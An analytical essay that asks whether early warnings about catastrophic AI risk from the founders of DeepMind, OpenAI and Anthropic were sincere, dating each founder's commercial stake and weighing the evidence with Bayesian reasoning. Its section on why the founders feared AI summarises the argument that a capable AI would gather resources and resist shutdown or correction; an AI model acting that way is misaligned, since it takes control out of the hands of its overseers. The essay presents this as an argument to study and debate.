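# What AI lab founders wrote about catastrophic AI risk before their companies made money

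## The founders, their companies and when each gained a commercial stake

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Between about 2008 and 2019, several of their founders and future founders said that advanced AI might destroy or disempower humanity. Some said so in blog posts and interviews, others to investors, in private emails or in research papers. They were describing catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Most of them also wanted to build this technology, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can.

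The founders' early remarks about AI risk became evidence in a political argument in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators to license the most capable AI models. Two weeks later he, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics suspected self-interest. A licensing rule that a rich company can afford to obey may keep a poorer one out of the market, and a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it. That October Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the three men by name of trying to capture the regulators. His employer had an interest too, since Meta gave its own models away and stood to lose from strict rules. Defenders answered that the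 same people had given similar warnings years earlier, when they had nothing to sell.

According to the early-record argument, founders' later concern about catastrophic AI risk is sincere because they voiced concern before they had a commercial stake. A commercial stake is anything of market value that a speaker could gain from being believed, including equity, investment, customers, recruits or favourable regulation. The founders acquired their stakes at very different times, so the argument needs a separate cut-off date for each founder rather than a single one such as "before 2020".

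### The people

Shane Legg began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003 and wrote his thesis on machine superintelligence. According to a TIME profile, he met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Hassabis had designed video games and owned a games studio before he turned to neuroscience. Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a political activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in 2024.

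OpenAI had four principal founders. When it was founded, Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that gives young companies money and advice in return for shares, and Elon Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever left a research post at Google to lead the scientific work. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, built the organisation and is now its president.

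Amodei trained as a physicist and worked on AI at Google before he joined OpenAI in 2016. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues.

### Why they feared advanced AI

The basic argument is that an AI system pursues whatever objective its designers have managed to give it, and people are bad at writing down everything they care about, so a system need not be malicious to be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a system whose only aim is to make paperclips, which has no reason to spare anything people value unless that aim includes it. Making the system more intelligent does not supply what its designers left out, because intelligence in this argument means skill at reaching goals, and a very skilful system can have a very odd goal.

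Money, computing power and raw materials help with almost any goal, and almost any goal is harder to reach if someone switches the system off or rewrites its instructions. On this argument, a sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its goal. It would harm people without any ill will, much as road builders harm wildlife when they cut through a wood. Some writers also expected a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which would leave little time to correct mistakes.

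Critics have disputed every step of this argument. AI may not arrive as a single agent with one fixed goal, weaker systems may fail first in ways researchers can learn from, and a system that learns from human writing may absorb much of what people mean. Legg has moved some way toward this view. He told TIME in 2023 that later research had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting AI systems to understand human values, and he put the chance of solving the problem by 2028 at 70%. People who are still worried reply that a system can understand what people want without acting on it, and most of the disagreement is now about that possibility.

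The founders developed this argument under two common influences. One was the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, helped to set up in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky hoped to design what he called Friendly AI, which would stay safe for humanity however intelligent it became. The other influence was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which set out the case at length for a general audience. Musk recommended it within weeks of its publication in summer 2014, and Altman praised it early in 2015. Google had bought DeepMind months before the book came out, so it could not have influenced what Legg and Hassabis said while they were starting their company, but Bostrom's earlier papers and the Singularity Institute may have.

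Several people who take an argument from the same book are weaker evidence that it is right than several who reach it independently. They may still believe it entirely, and the early-record argument is about belief. More awkwardly, the people who took these ideas seriously were also, in 2010, some of the few who might fund an AGI company. The Singularity Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel, and Hassabis went there to find him. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by the journalist Hodson for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak, though what he really needed was one minute with Thiel.

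### When each gained a stake

Company records and court papers establish most of the dates. For DeepMind, the dates come from the British company register, in Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* and *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. For OpenAI, the best source is Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and the company, which went to trial in 2026. In January of that year, the judge set out a largely undisputed history of the organisation in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. OpenAI (2025) added the legal formation dates in its counterclaims. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* covers the company's later change of legal form, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) gives the size of one founder's holding.

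| Date | Event | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Hassabis presents DeepMind at the Singularity Summit (Hodson) | He is seeking Thiel's investment |
| 23 September 2010 | DeepMind's legal existence begins as a shell company, Friars 2022 Limited, which takes the DeepMind name in November (Companies House) | The founders have a company to own |
| February 2011 | A venture capitalist joins the board and DeepMind issues shares (Companies House) | Probably the first outside money |
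| 24 January 2014 | Google's directors replace the founders on DeepMind's board (Companies House) | Google pays about $600 million (Hodson) |
| 8 December 2015 | OpenAI incorporates as a non-profit (OpenAI) | No equity exists |
| 19 September 2018 | OpenAI legally forms its profit-making arm, OpenAI LP (OpenAI) | Equity becomes possible |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the new arm (FindLaw) | Employees and investors can earn a capped return |
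| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion (FindLaw) | Microsoft may take up to $20 billion in profits |
| 2021 | Amodei and former OpenAI colleagues found Anthropic | The founders hold equity from the start |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (FindLaw) | Microsoft agrees to invest a further $10 billion in January 2023 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's profit-making arm becomes a public benefit corporation (Bloomberg Government) | In May 2026 Brockman values his holding at almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law) |

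It is fairly safe to infer that DeepMind's first outside money came from the shares it issued on 25 February 2011. The register does not name the buyers, but Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, had joined the board two days earlier. Hodson put the first round at £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), relying on *The New York Times*, gave Thiel's investment as about $2.25 million, which is the same sum at the early 2011 exchange rate.

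Hassabis's commercial interest began even earlier. He was courting an investor in August 2010, before the company legally existed, and he has said that he spent a year preparing for the meeting. Anything he told potential backers from about 2009 onwards was therefore said while he was seeking their money. According to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Hassabis held 3,435,605 of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares when Google bought it, or about 21%, while Founders Fund held 27%. A proportional share of $600 million would have been about $126 million, which fits Hodson's estimate of around £100 million at 2019 exchange rates. Hassabis still had a financial interest in DeepMind's success after the sale. Five years later, he and the other founders were still waiting for the date when they could leave with their full payment.

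Legg went longer without an apparent commercial stake. He had no AGI company to promote during his doctorate, and nothing before his meeting with Hassabis in 2009 points to a stake in one. The register shows him becoming a director only on 23 December 2011, but his stake may have begun earlier, since TIME describes him as chief scientist from the founding. His June 2011 interview with the discussion site LessWrong, which his defenders like to quote, came well before 2020 but after DeepMind had begun to take investors' money.

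The commercial stake of OpenAI's founders is harder to date because the company began as a charity. Its founding document stated that nobody would gain privately from it, and Altman told senators in 2023 that he held no equity. Judged by equity alone, the founders had no stake before September 2018, but money and recruitment entered their plans much sooner. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's summary of the trial exhibits for *The Verge*, includes a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed paying the future lab's researchers partly in Y Combinator shares. He reasoned that they would face less of a conflict of interest if their wealth did not depend on what they built. In December 2015 Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. A lab that pays less than Google benefits a good deal if applicants believe its mission is urgent,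 even when nobody owns shares in it. Altman's blog posts of February and March 2015 came before all of this, though he was already running an investment firm.

OpenAI's founders first had a prospect of personal wealth in 2017, when they concluded that AGI would cost more than donors would give and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Field described a draft from that September that gave Musk 51.20% of the shares, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, and the first employees, listed by name, smaller amounts. That month Brockman asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, according to the judge's order on FindLaw, he wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions. So at least one founder was thinking about his own fortune about eighteen months before the public heard of a profit-making arm.

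The notes are not enough to establish what Brockman believed about AI, since a person can fear a technology and also hope to get rich from it. There is also evidence on the other side, because that same September he and Sutskever told Musk they would give up equity and personal control to keep working with him, but would not accept one man having absolute power over AGI.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and took no money out. He left its board in February 2018 but kept paying for its offices until 2020, and in March 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new for-profit arm. He did have other business interests. A timeline published by OpenAI (2024) includes his January 2018 warning that the lab would fail unless it merged into Tesla. OpenAI selected the emails in that timeline while fighting his lawsuit, but the judge's order also records that he proposed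 attaching the lab to Tesla as its "cash cow". In 2023 he founded xAI, which Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) described as a direct competitor, so his criticism of OpenAI since then has involved a commercial stake that his donations did not.

Amodei published his first safety research in 2016 as an employee of Google, then worked for OpenAI while it was purely a non-profit. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees into its for-profit arm, where they could receive the capped return. The period before 2020 therefore includes most of a year in which he could have profited from OpenAI's commercial success. He became a founder with equity in 2021, when he and his colleagues started Anthropic.

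## What an early warning can and cannot prove

People usually cite the early record to answer the claim that AI companies made up the danger to advertise themselves. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, did so in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. Her year-by-year account of the people who worried about advanced AI begins in 2008, before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the theory of a corporate "PR stunt" was demonstrably false because the concerns go back decades, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

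Grace and Krueger are clearly right about where the idea of AI risk came from, but a company can exploit an idea it did not invent. One of Grace's readers replied that the founders obviously did not invent AI risk as hype, but said he could not rule out that they were using it that way. Krueger also granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made a claim about the founders themselves. In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, which he published two years after ChatGPT came out, he wagered that what the founders of the leading AI companies said a decade earlier was close to what they really thought. An argument of this kind, about what particular people believed, needs five premises:

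1. The record is authentic and correctly dated.
2. It concerns catastrophic AI risk and not some milder worry.
3. The speaker had no commercial stake at the time.
4. People without a stake rarely voice such a fear unless they hold it.
5. The speaker still held the belief when making the later statements that the record is supposed to support.

### Testing the premises

Old remarks often circulate without their full wording or context. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. According to Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, the line later went viral without its date, and people usually share it without the second half. The date is evidence against the claim that he was promoting ChatGPT. It also shows that he made the remark in the same month as he sent an email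 about how to pay researchers at what became OpenAI.

Even the date on an organiser's own page can be wrong. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI research. Its page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had already announced the letter on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). A nine-month error could make a statement Altman made before the planning of OpenAI appear to come from the middle of it. The date is the easiest premise to check, since a second report, an archived copy or a court exhibit will usually settle it.

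It is harder to be sure what a speaker feared. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said in 2023 that AI posed an "existential risk", but Lovely pointed out that Schmidt meant a great many people being harmed or killed, mostly through people misusing AI. Amodei's early concerns also went beyond loss of control. In August 2015 he was a scientific adviser to the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records his suggestion that the military and strategic uses of advanced AI, which might upset nuclear deterrence, could be among its most serious and least studied risks. Someone who fears that kind of catastrophe may want quite different rules from someone who fears that AI will escape human control. Other warnings are clearer. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) was probably the greatest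 threat to humanity's continued existence, so he was clearly writing about extinction rather than a lesser harm such as lost jobs.

The premise that fails most often is that the founders had no commercial stake. Hassabis was looking for investors before DeepMind legally existed, and OpenAI needed recruits before anyone could own shares in it. People can also have motives other than money, such as the pleasure of being the first to see the danger or the hope of being the one who averts it. Defenders can reply that the argument is meant to exclude only commercial motives, and that Legg, at least, was writing about the subject before there was any sign of a company. They can also explain why so many founders of AI companies were worried without supposing that any of them lied. As another of Grace's readers observed, people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to start an AI company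 and also have more reason to fear AI.

People with nothing to sell may still claim to fear the end of the world without meaning it, to seem interesting or to fit in with friends. But in 2009 few people shared that fear. Grace remembered about twenty people near San Francisco Bay who took the danger seriously, though many more commented on the relevant blogs. GiveWell reported that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before 2015, so a researcher who wanted to impress colleagues would have done better to choose another topic. However, a warning that sounded odd in a computer science department could help someone meet an investor at the Singularity Summit. The assumption that people had little to gain from an insincere warning is therefore much safer for some audiences than for others.

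Finally, a founder who held a belief in 2010 may no longer have held it by 2023. Lovely thinks the early statements were honest, but he also noticed that the later ones were softer. In November 2023 Altman said he did not think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei wrote a long essay on the benefits of AI, partly in answer to his reputation as a "doomer". If fear were good advertising, the founders would probably have used more of it as they competed for customers. But the softening fits equally well with a founder who no longer needed fear to attract donors and researchers, and with one who had honestly changed his mind. The early record cannot show which explanation is right because it ends before the softening began.

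### Four different conclusions

People who cite early warnings tend to treat four separate conclusions as one: that the founder raised the concern before having a commercial stake, that the founder believed it, that this belief caused the founder's later calls for regulation, and that the regulation would be good.

An authentic record can prove that a founder warned of catastrophic risk before their company made money. It can also be evidence that the founder believed the warning at the time, but not that they believed it later. The strength of that evidence depends on who the founder was and whom they were addressing.

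An early warning does much less to show what caused a founder's later advocacy. A founder might sincerely think AI could kill everyone and still ask for licensing mainly because licences would hold back competitors. To separate the two motives, one has to look at cases where fear and commercial interest favoured opposite positions, and see which prevailed. One such case was California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely called the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Both Google and OpenAI opposed it. A company's lobbying may not reflect its founder's private opinion, and a founder who fears AI can still think a particular bill is badly drafted. A blog post from 2015 doesn't help determine whether either explains the opposition to this bill.

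A founder's early record of warning about AI has no bearing on whether his policy proposals are good. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and governance, attacked Altman's proposals in May 2023. Altman and two co-authors had asked for regulation of the most capable AI systems, but wanted companies and open-source projects below a certain level of capability to be exempt from licences and audits. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, Bryson took this as a request for help in cornering the market. She argued that a burden on all the most advanced developers would help the company already ahead, while the exemption would spare ordinary software firms the checks that other industries accept.

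Someone who feared only the most powerful systems would exempt the same products from audits, so the proposal is poor evidence of Altman's motive. Bryson's objection to the policy doesn't depend on that motive. Exempting most AI products could be a mistake even if Altman has been honestly afraid for years, just as a selfish company could propose a good law.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drew a similar distinction, though they are among the people most afraid of advanced AI. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argued that chief executives' motives have no bearing on how very intelligent machines would behave, and that one has to study the technology to find that out.

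### How much a statement is worth

A commercial stake weakens an early warning without making it worthless, as a simple calculation can illustrate. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 200 people might warn about AI, half of them sincerely. If 60% of the sincere people give a public warning, and 10% of the insincere people give the same warning for some other reason, then 60 of the 70 people who speak are sincere. Hearing a person give the warning therefore raises the probability that they are sincere from 50% to about 86%.

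Now suppose that all of them are recruiting staff or raising money from people who already fear AI. More of the insincere have a reason to speak, and their share rises from 10% to 30%. Ninety people give the warning, 60 of them sincere, and the probability falls to about 67%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds is:

odds after the statement = odds before × (share of the sincere who would make it ÷ share of the insincere who would make it)

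The ratio in brackets is 6 in the first case and 2 in the second. Only the ratio matters, so a warning that 6% of sincere people and 1% of insincere people would give is as informative as one that 60% and 10% would give. When the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1, and however alarming the warning sounds, a listener learns nothing from it about the speaker's sincerity.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A reader who distrusts technology executives might begin with a 20% chance that a founder is sincere. The same two warnings would raise that to 60% and 33%, respectively. Two reasonable people can therefore agree on how strong an old blog post is as evidence and still disagree about whether the founder who wrote it was sincere.

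The likelihood ratios for several founders' warnings can be multiplied only if the founders spoke independently. For simplicity, suppose a group of founders is either all sincere or all insincere, again with even odds. If three of them spoke independently and each statement had a ratio of 6, the combined ratio would be 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, and the probability of sincerity would be 99.5%.

That multiplication is valid only if, once we know whether the founders are sincere, one founder's statement makes another's no more likely. Suppose instead that everyone in the circle repeats the warning in years when they are all reading a certain book, and nobody does in other years. Once the first founder has spoken, the second and third are certain to follow, whether or not they believe the warning. Their statements each have a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 86%. In an intermediate case, a sincere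 colleague might follow the first speaker 80% of the time and an insincere one 40% of the time. Each further statement then has a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 24, and the probability is 96%.

The founders' warnings were not fully independent of one another. Musk and Altman had both praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Amodei read drafts of Altman's two *Machine Intelligence* posts. Yudkowsky and Soares have written that they spoke to both Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded. Ten worrying quotations from 2014 and 2015 may therefore provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. These connections don't suggest that anyone was pretending, since friends commonly convince one another.

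Answers from people outside the circle are more useful because they did not come from the same conversations. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers that Grace led, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome of advanced AI, such as human extinction. Respondents had little to gain by pretending. We can't judge Altman's or Hassabis's sincerity from the survey, but it makes such a fear less surprising in someone who worked in the field.

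### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can believe each other about which way they will step, because neither wants a collision. Cheap talk is harder to believe when the speaker and listener have different interests. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, opens with the point that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know if others can see that they have a reason to misrepresent it.

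One way out is a costly signal, an act that is evidence of belief because someone without the belief would be unlikely to pay its price. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in 2023 in a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They were interested mainly in promises and threats, so they defined a costly signal by the political, reputational or financial price the sender pays for failing to follow through. They described four kinds:

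- A company ties its hands when it makes a commitment in public and would be embarrassed to break it.
- It accepts sunk costs when it pays at the start, for instance by building expensive facilities for testing its models.
- It takes on instalment costs when it agrees to keep paying later, for instance by submitting to continued verification.
- It bears reducible costs when it pays at the start but may recover the money, for instance by making models whose workings people can understand.

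Safety research often also makes a company's product more reliable. A company with no fear of catastrophe might well pay for such research, so the spending is weaker evidence of belief in the risk than its size would suggest.

To be strong evidence of sincerity, a sacrifice also has to be large for the person making it. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. According to GiveWell, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Musk's gift was therefore enormous by the field's standards, but it was small relative to his wealth. It is better evidence of sincerity than a tweet, but much weaker evidence than a researcher turning down most of a salary.

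Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up equity in 2017, but they would have lost something only if Musk had accepted. The ethics board that DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained from Google in 2014 may be better evidence that they were concerned about the risk, if asking for it could have ended the sale of their company.

Warning about catastrophic AI risk became less risky to a person's reputation over time. A young researcher who talked about superintelligence in 2008 risked looking foolish to future employers. By June 2018, Allan Dafoe of the Future of Humanity Institute could tell *The New York Times* that people were now able to discuss the risks without seeming lost in science fiction (Metz, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*). *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a theoretical paper on how companies display good intentions,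 discusses this kind of change and how easily a company could send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. Early warnings are better evidence than later ones because the speaker was less likely to have a stake and more likely to be harmed by giving the warning.

People could sign the open letter of January 2015 without committing themselves to much. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter does not mention extinction. A separate document on research priorities covers loss of control over advanced AI, among many other subjects. Seven months later, GiveWell could not tell how far the signatories had meant to endorse research on that problem.

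All three of DeepMind's founders signed the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), and their names are among the first ten in the version that *AI Magazine* printed. Musk also signed, as did Sutskever, who was then at Google. Altman and Amodei are not among the prominent signatories on the Future of Life Institute's page, although the full list is much longer. CSER counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories when it announced the letter. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time the magazine went to press, according to an editor's note beside the text.

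The more telling signatures came from people who were not worried. Yann LeCun signed while running Facebook's AI laboratory. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, and in 2018 he told a conference that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed too. According to Lovely, he told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

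If half of the worried leaders in AI would have signed such a letter, and 40% of the unworried ones would have too, a signature would raise the probability that a signer was sincere from 50% to only about 56%. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, but worried leaders cannot have been much more likely to sign than unworried ones. Hassabis and Legg had also sold their company to Google a year before, so their signatures don't meet the test of having no commercial stake either.

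The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has stronger wording. It came out of a private meeting that the institute held that January at the Asilomar Hotel in California, which Musk, Hassabis, LeCun and Etzioni attended. Number 21 of its 23 principles mentions "catastrophic or existential risks". It requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", so a person who expects no impact can accept it without changing anything. Under another principle, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but there is no procedure for deciding whether a team has cut corners.

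About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and more than 2,300 other people have signed the Asilomar AI Principles. An endorsement gives critics something to quote if the signer's company later joins a race, so it constrains the signer a little. But it adds hardly any evidence of what the signer feared in 2017 beyond what they said elsewhere. At the Asilomar meeting, for example, Musk told the audience that humanity was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation.

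### Executives who dismissed the danger

Anyone who searches ten years of interviews with enough technology executives will find some frightening statements. If we look only at the executives who later called for regulation, the early record will seem more impressive than it is. A fair test has to include the many people with similar interests who said the opposite.

Mark Zuckerberg is the best-known skeptic of these warnings. On 19 November 2014 he invited Musk to dinner with LeCun and others from Facebook, who tried to persuade Musk that his fears were wrong. Metz reported that Musk did not change his mind. In a 2016 interview Zuckerberg described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. According to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he expected machines to go on serving people "unless we really mess something up". In 2017 he called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible".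 Zuckerberg had a large commercial stake in AI himself. Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* noted that AI was one of Facebook's main priorities and could become fundamental to its business.

Andrew Ng had built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015 he told a reporter for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no realistic path from the work he and his colleagues were doing to the machines Musk feared. A year later, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). But he readily said that AI would take people's jobs, which someone selling the technology might have avoided saying.

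LeCun's position was milder. In City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, he did not rule out an existential threat, but thought people "would have to be very stupid" to let it happen. In a comment on V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), a reader called Vika wrote that Ng thought it useless to look more than five years ahead, while LeCun thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people thinking about its long-term safety. This may be why LeCun felt able to sign the 2015 letter.

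Lovely made the same comparison for a later period. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had gained from the AI boom. He reasoned that if talk of extinction were good for business, their leaders should have been spreading it. Among the current heads of those firms, he found only Musk saying explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018.

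These cases rule out the crudest form of the hype theory, in which anyone with money in AI will play up the danger. They do not rule out a more careful version, in which people play the danger up or down depending on what helps their company. Facebook, Baidu and Amazon already had customers, cash and thousands of engineers, and they had regulation to fear. Lovely, citing Metz's later book *Genius Makers*, wrote that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Zuckerberg's reassurance served his interests, as a warning might have served someone else's. DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, by contrast, had no product to regulate, and they needed money and staff from a small world in which many people were already afraid of AI.

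A closer comparison would therefore be with the few other young companies that wanted to build AGI. Both founders of one such company, the American start-up Vicarious, signed the 2015 letter, but for the reasons above, signing it is very weak evidence of what they thought. With so few companies to compare, it helps more to look at what the same founder told different audiences, especially those he wanted nothing from.

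Selective quotation can also distort the record of a single person. Within weeks of telling Zuckerberg's guests that AI was dangerous, Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. In 2018 Hassabis told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He thought the threat had not arrived but that people should prepare for it in the meantime. Someone could quote only his remark about Musk to show that he had never been alarmed, or only his remark about preparing to show that he always had been.

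## Shane Legg's warnings before and just after DeepMind was founded

Legg wrote about the dangers of superintelligent machines as a doctoral student, two years before DeepMind was founded. He discussed them again in a blog post and a public talk in 2009, and in an interview in 2011, after co-founding the company. A commercial motive is harder to rule out for the statements he made closer to the founding.

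### The 2008 thesis

Legg submitted his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, to the University of Lugano in June 2008. It is mostly mathematics and centers on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It can't be run because it needs infinite computing power, but Legg used it as a model to study the abilities and limits of superintelligent machines.

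Shane Legg left the question of danger to the last chapter of his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. He opened the chapter by saying that the topic was "almost taboo" among researchers, who thought it belonged in science fiction. He wanted to show only that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines, and did not try to prove that they would arrive or say when.

Legg first argued that if the brain is a physical machine, it is unlikely to be the most intelligent one possible. It runs on about 25 watts, whereas a large supercomputer of the time drew 10 megawatts, and signals travel along a microchip's wires about four million times faster than along a nerve fibre. He then discussed three ways of building an intelligent machine: scaling down a theory such as AIXI until it could run on a real computer, simulating the brain, and evolving an intelligence inside a computer.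 He could not say how likely any of them was to work, but it was not obvious that all of them would fail. Because the consequences of success would be so large, he thought people should study those consequences in advance.

Legg expected someone to build a much more powerful machine soon after the first convincing demonstration of machine intelligence. He repeated the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that, because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Legg defined a superintelligent machine as one that could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He wrote that power "amplifies intention" and that such a machine would come close to having absolute power. It might bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario".

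Legg thought that even a small chance of this in the foreseeable future was a reason to prepare early. He argued that waiting until intelligent machines seemed close would leave too little time, because societies settle moral questions slowly and still disagreed about racial and sexual equality after centuries of argument. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on the safe development of AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

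In the passage on danger, which takes up less than three pages, Legg almost certainly meant catastrophic AI risk and not a milder harm such as lost jobs. He wrote of "disaster", and among the people who had drawn attention to the danger he named Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees, both known for their work on threats to human survival. But he did not mention extinction or describe how the disaster might happen, which leaves some room for doubt.

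### A fund for building AGI safely

In an August 2009 blog post, "Funding safe AGI", Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute about how to make AI safe. As he understood it, the institute thought AGI was so dangerous that the only hope of making it safe was a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a design it could prove correct. Legg compared this to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail.

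He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising AGI teams, drop those that made no progress and take on others with new ideas. Researchers would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began making serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The plan works only if people can recognise serious progress in time to act on it. In his thesis, Legg had warned against waiting for signs of such progress. He could reply that some safety work would already be under way, and that nobody can do the rest before knowing what kind of machine they are dealing with. His approach and the one he attributed to the institute still differ mainly on how much of the work can be done before then.

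The post is also less clear evidence of sincerity than the thesis, because Legg wanted to build AGI himself. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated interview on a wiki, Legg was asked what he would love to accomplish before he died. He answered that he would like to invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place. The kind of fund he proposed would have paid people like him. Including the word "safe" in the title could have helped attract money, because in 2009 several of the people most willing to pay for such work were also worried about safety.

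### The Halloween talk

On 31 October 2009 Legg spoke for two hours at Birkbeck College in London to UKH+, a group of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. His last slide, number 43, was titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". David Wood, who chaired the meeting, described it two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009). Legg's slides and a video were also available online, so there is little doubt about what he presented or when.

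The slide began with three assumptions about the early 2020s:

1. Desktop computers that can do a million billion calculations a second, or one petaflop, will be widely available.
2. AI researchers will have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of many-layered neural network.
3. Researchers will understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward.

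Wood thought the assumption about desktop computers was a modest extrapolation of current trends. Legg spent most of the talk on the algorithms. One example was a scaled-down version of AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses and a simple Pac-Man game, although nobody had programmed it with good strategies for either. Its developers were now teaching it draughts. He also described genetically modified mice in which researchers could switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off. He had asked several researchers in the field whether they would understand that system by 2020, and they typically said they would well before then.

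From these assumptions, Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain, and that some would get promising results and gain access to the supercomputers of the time. Those would run at an exaflop, a thousand times the speed of the desktop computers.

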